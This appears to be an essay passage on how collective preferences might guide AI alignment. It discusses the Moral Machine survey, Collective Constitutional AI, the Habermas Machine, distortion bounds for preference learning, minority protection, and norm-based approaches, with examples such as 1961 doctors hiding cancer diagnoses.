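Surveys can show whether real moral disagreements have a pattern. The Moral Machine, a website run by Awad and colleagues, asked visitors whom a self-driving car should save when it can't save everyone. In 2018 the researchers reported almost 40 million choices by people in 233 countries and territories. Most visitors preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but these preferences varied in strength between countries. The preference for saving the young was weaker in a group that included many East Asian countries, and people in countries with a weaker rule of law were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally.

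These differences are too regular to be random errors around one common standard, so an average would partly depend on which countries had the most visitors. The visitors had also chosen to take part, and many were young men. Noothigattu and other researchers used answers from 1.3 million of them to build models of individual voters, then combined the models to decide new dilemmas. Their system could decide quickly, but its decisions reflected the imbalance among the visitors. People also answered alone, in a few seconds, without hearing why anyone disagreed.

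Collective Constitutional AI, a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, asked people to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. In 2023, about 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the widely supported statements into a list of principles, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own, and trained a model on it. This model showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's principles in a test covering nine social categories, and did about as well on language and mathematics. The tests didn't measure whether the participants would have approved of the model's answers in difficult cases, where two popular principles may conflict.

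In the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024, each member of a small group writes an opinion on a public policy question. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them. A voting rule then picks one, the group criticises it, and the system writes a revised version. The experiments involved more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points. The human mediators were other participants, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than a professional mediator.

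Drafting a new statement can produce a compromise that nobody proposed at the start, which voting on existing options cannot do. But the Habermas Machine still uses a voting rule to choose between drafts. People may also endorse a statement because it is vague. For example, three councillors could all sign a promise to protect the town at reasonable cost and still disagree about the wall.

Groups can also publish several positions instead of one. Fish and colleagues tested this in *Generative Social Choice* by using a language model to write five statements about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. Of 100 Americans, 93 felt that the set represented them mostly or perfectly. This is a good way to report what people think, but someone still has to decide what the chatbot will do.

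### Who counts, and how much

All of these methods need a list of participants, and a vote can't settle who should be on the list. Collective Constitutional AI consulted only Americans, although people in many countries use chatbots. A flood defence affects people who will live in the town fifty years from now, and they can't be consulted. Organisers can draw a representative sample, as Tessler and colleagues did for an online citizens' assembly, and can appoint someone to speak for children or future residents. These steps make the choice of participants more defensible, but organisers still have to decide whose interests matter.

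It is also hard to compare how strongly different people feel. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how much this can reduce average benefit by dividing the best possible average by the average a method achieves. Its worst-case results assume that people choose noisily, with η measuring how sharply their choices respond to differences in benefit. For large η, the ratio can reach at least about η for ordinary preference learning. It is at most about η/2 for Nash learning, and no method that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee a much lower ratio. If η is 20, the best policy could provide about 20 times the average benefit of the one from ordinary preference learning.

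Asking each person a second question can help. Suppose people split evenly between two treatments. If they are all indifferent, someone who faces the same choice twice will pick the same treatment only about half the time. If half strongly prefer one treatment and half the other, almost everyone will repeat their answer. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in a group. Response times may also indicate how much people care. But the guarantees above put everyone's benefits on a common scale from 0 to 1, and more questions can't settle the moral issue of whether one patient's greatest relief should count as much as another's.

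Majorities can also override minorities. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes giving different views influence in proportion to the number of people who hold them, and proves that this generally means giving up strict majority rule. Polis, the platform behind Collective Constitutional AI, protects minorities by grouping participants according to how they vote and looking for statements that every group supports. If 95 per cent of a large group and 20 per cent of a small one agree with a statement, multiplying the two shares gives 0.19. A statement with 70 per cent support in both groups gets 0.49 and ranks higher. This holds even if the small group contains only a fifth of the participants, in which case the first statement has more supporters overall. However, a small group can also block a change that most people need, so requiring broad agreement may keep an unjust policy in place.

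Broad agreement can also be mistaken. In 1961, Donald Oken reported that about 90 per cent of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. When other researchers repeated the survey in the late 1970s, 97 per cent preferred to tell them. A system that learned from the doctors' agreement in 1961 would have hidden the diagnosis. Unlike a survey of doctors, deliberation gives people a chance to hear from patients and challenge factual claims. But discussion can also lead people to share an error, and an AI mediator might spread one, given how persuasive AI systems were in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. More agreement after a discussion is therefore weak evidence of a better decision, unless the participants also became more accurate on questions with checkable answers.

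### Negotiating norms instead of adding up preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, rather than aim to combine people's preferences. They think everyone with a stake in that role should negotiate and agree on the standards. A rater who marks an answer as harmful is usually judging it by a standard, not reporting what she would enjoy reading. The system should therefore use her judgments as evidence of what a good assistant should do.

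This can make agreement easier, because people may accept the same rules for different reasons. The doctors who disagree about survival and comfort might both accept that a medical assistant should explain every treatment, give honest odds and follow the patient's decision. They don't have to agree which treatment is best, and nobody has to compare their feelings on a common scale. Different systems could follow different standards, so a tutor might withhold an answer that a search engine should give at once.

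A rule like "follow the patient's decision" works because each patient can have her own treatment. The councillors could agree to consult residents, publish the costs and hold a vote, but they would still have to build one flood defence, and a vote could produce the same cycle as before. Negotiation also favours people who lose little by waiting or walking away. If a company can release its chatbot without an agreement, the people affected by it have little to bargain with. *Positive Alignment* (2026) partly responds to this by arguing that the standards for each role need a justification based on fair deliberation among those affected. Someone still has to decide what makes the deliberation fair, including who takes part and what happens if they don't agree.

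Existing standards are also not always good. In 1961, many doctors saw hiding a cancer diagnosis as part of their role, so an assistant that followed the profession's norms would have hidden it too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that patients had a stake in this rule and had never agreed to it. The reply is convincing, but it relies on a moral judgement that patients should have had a say, which a machine could not have learned by watching the doctors of the time.
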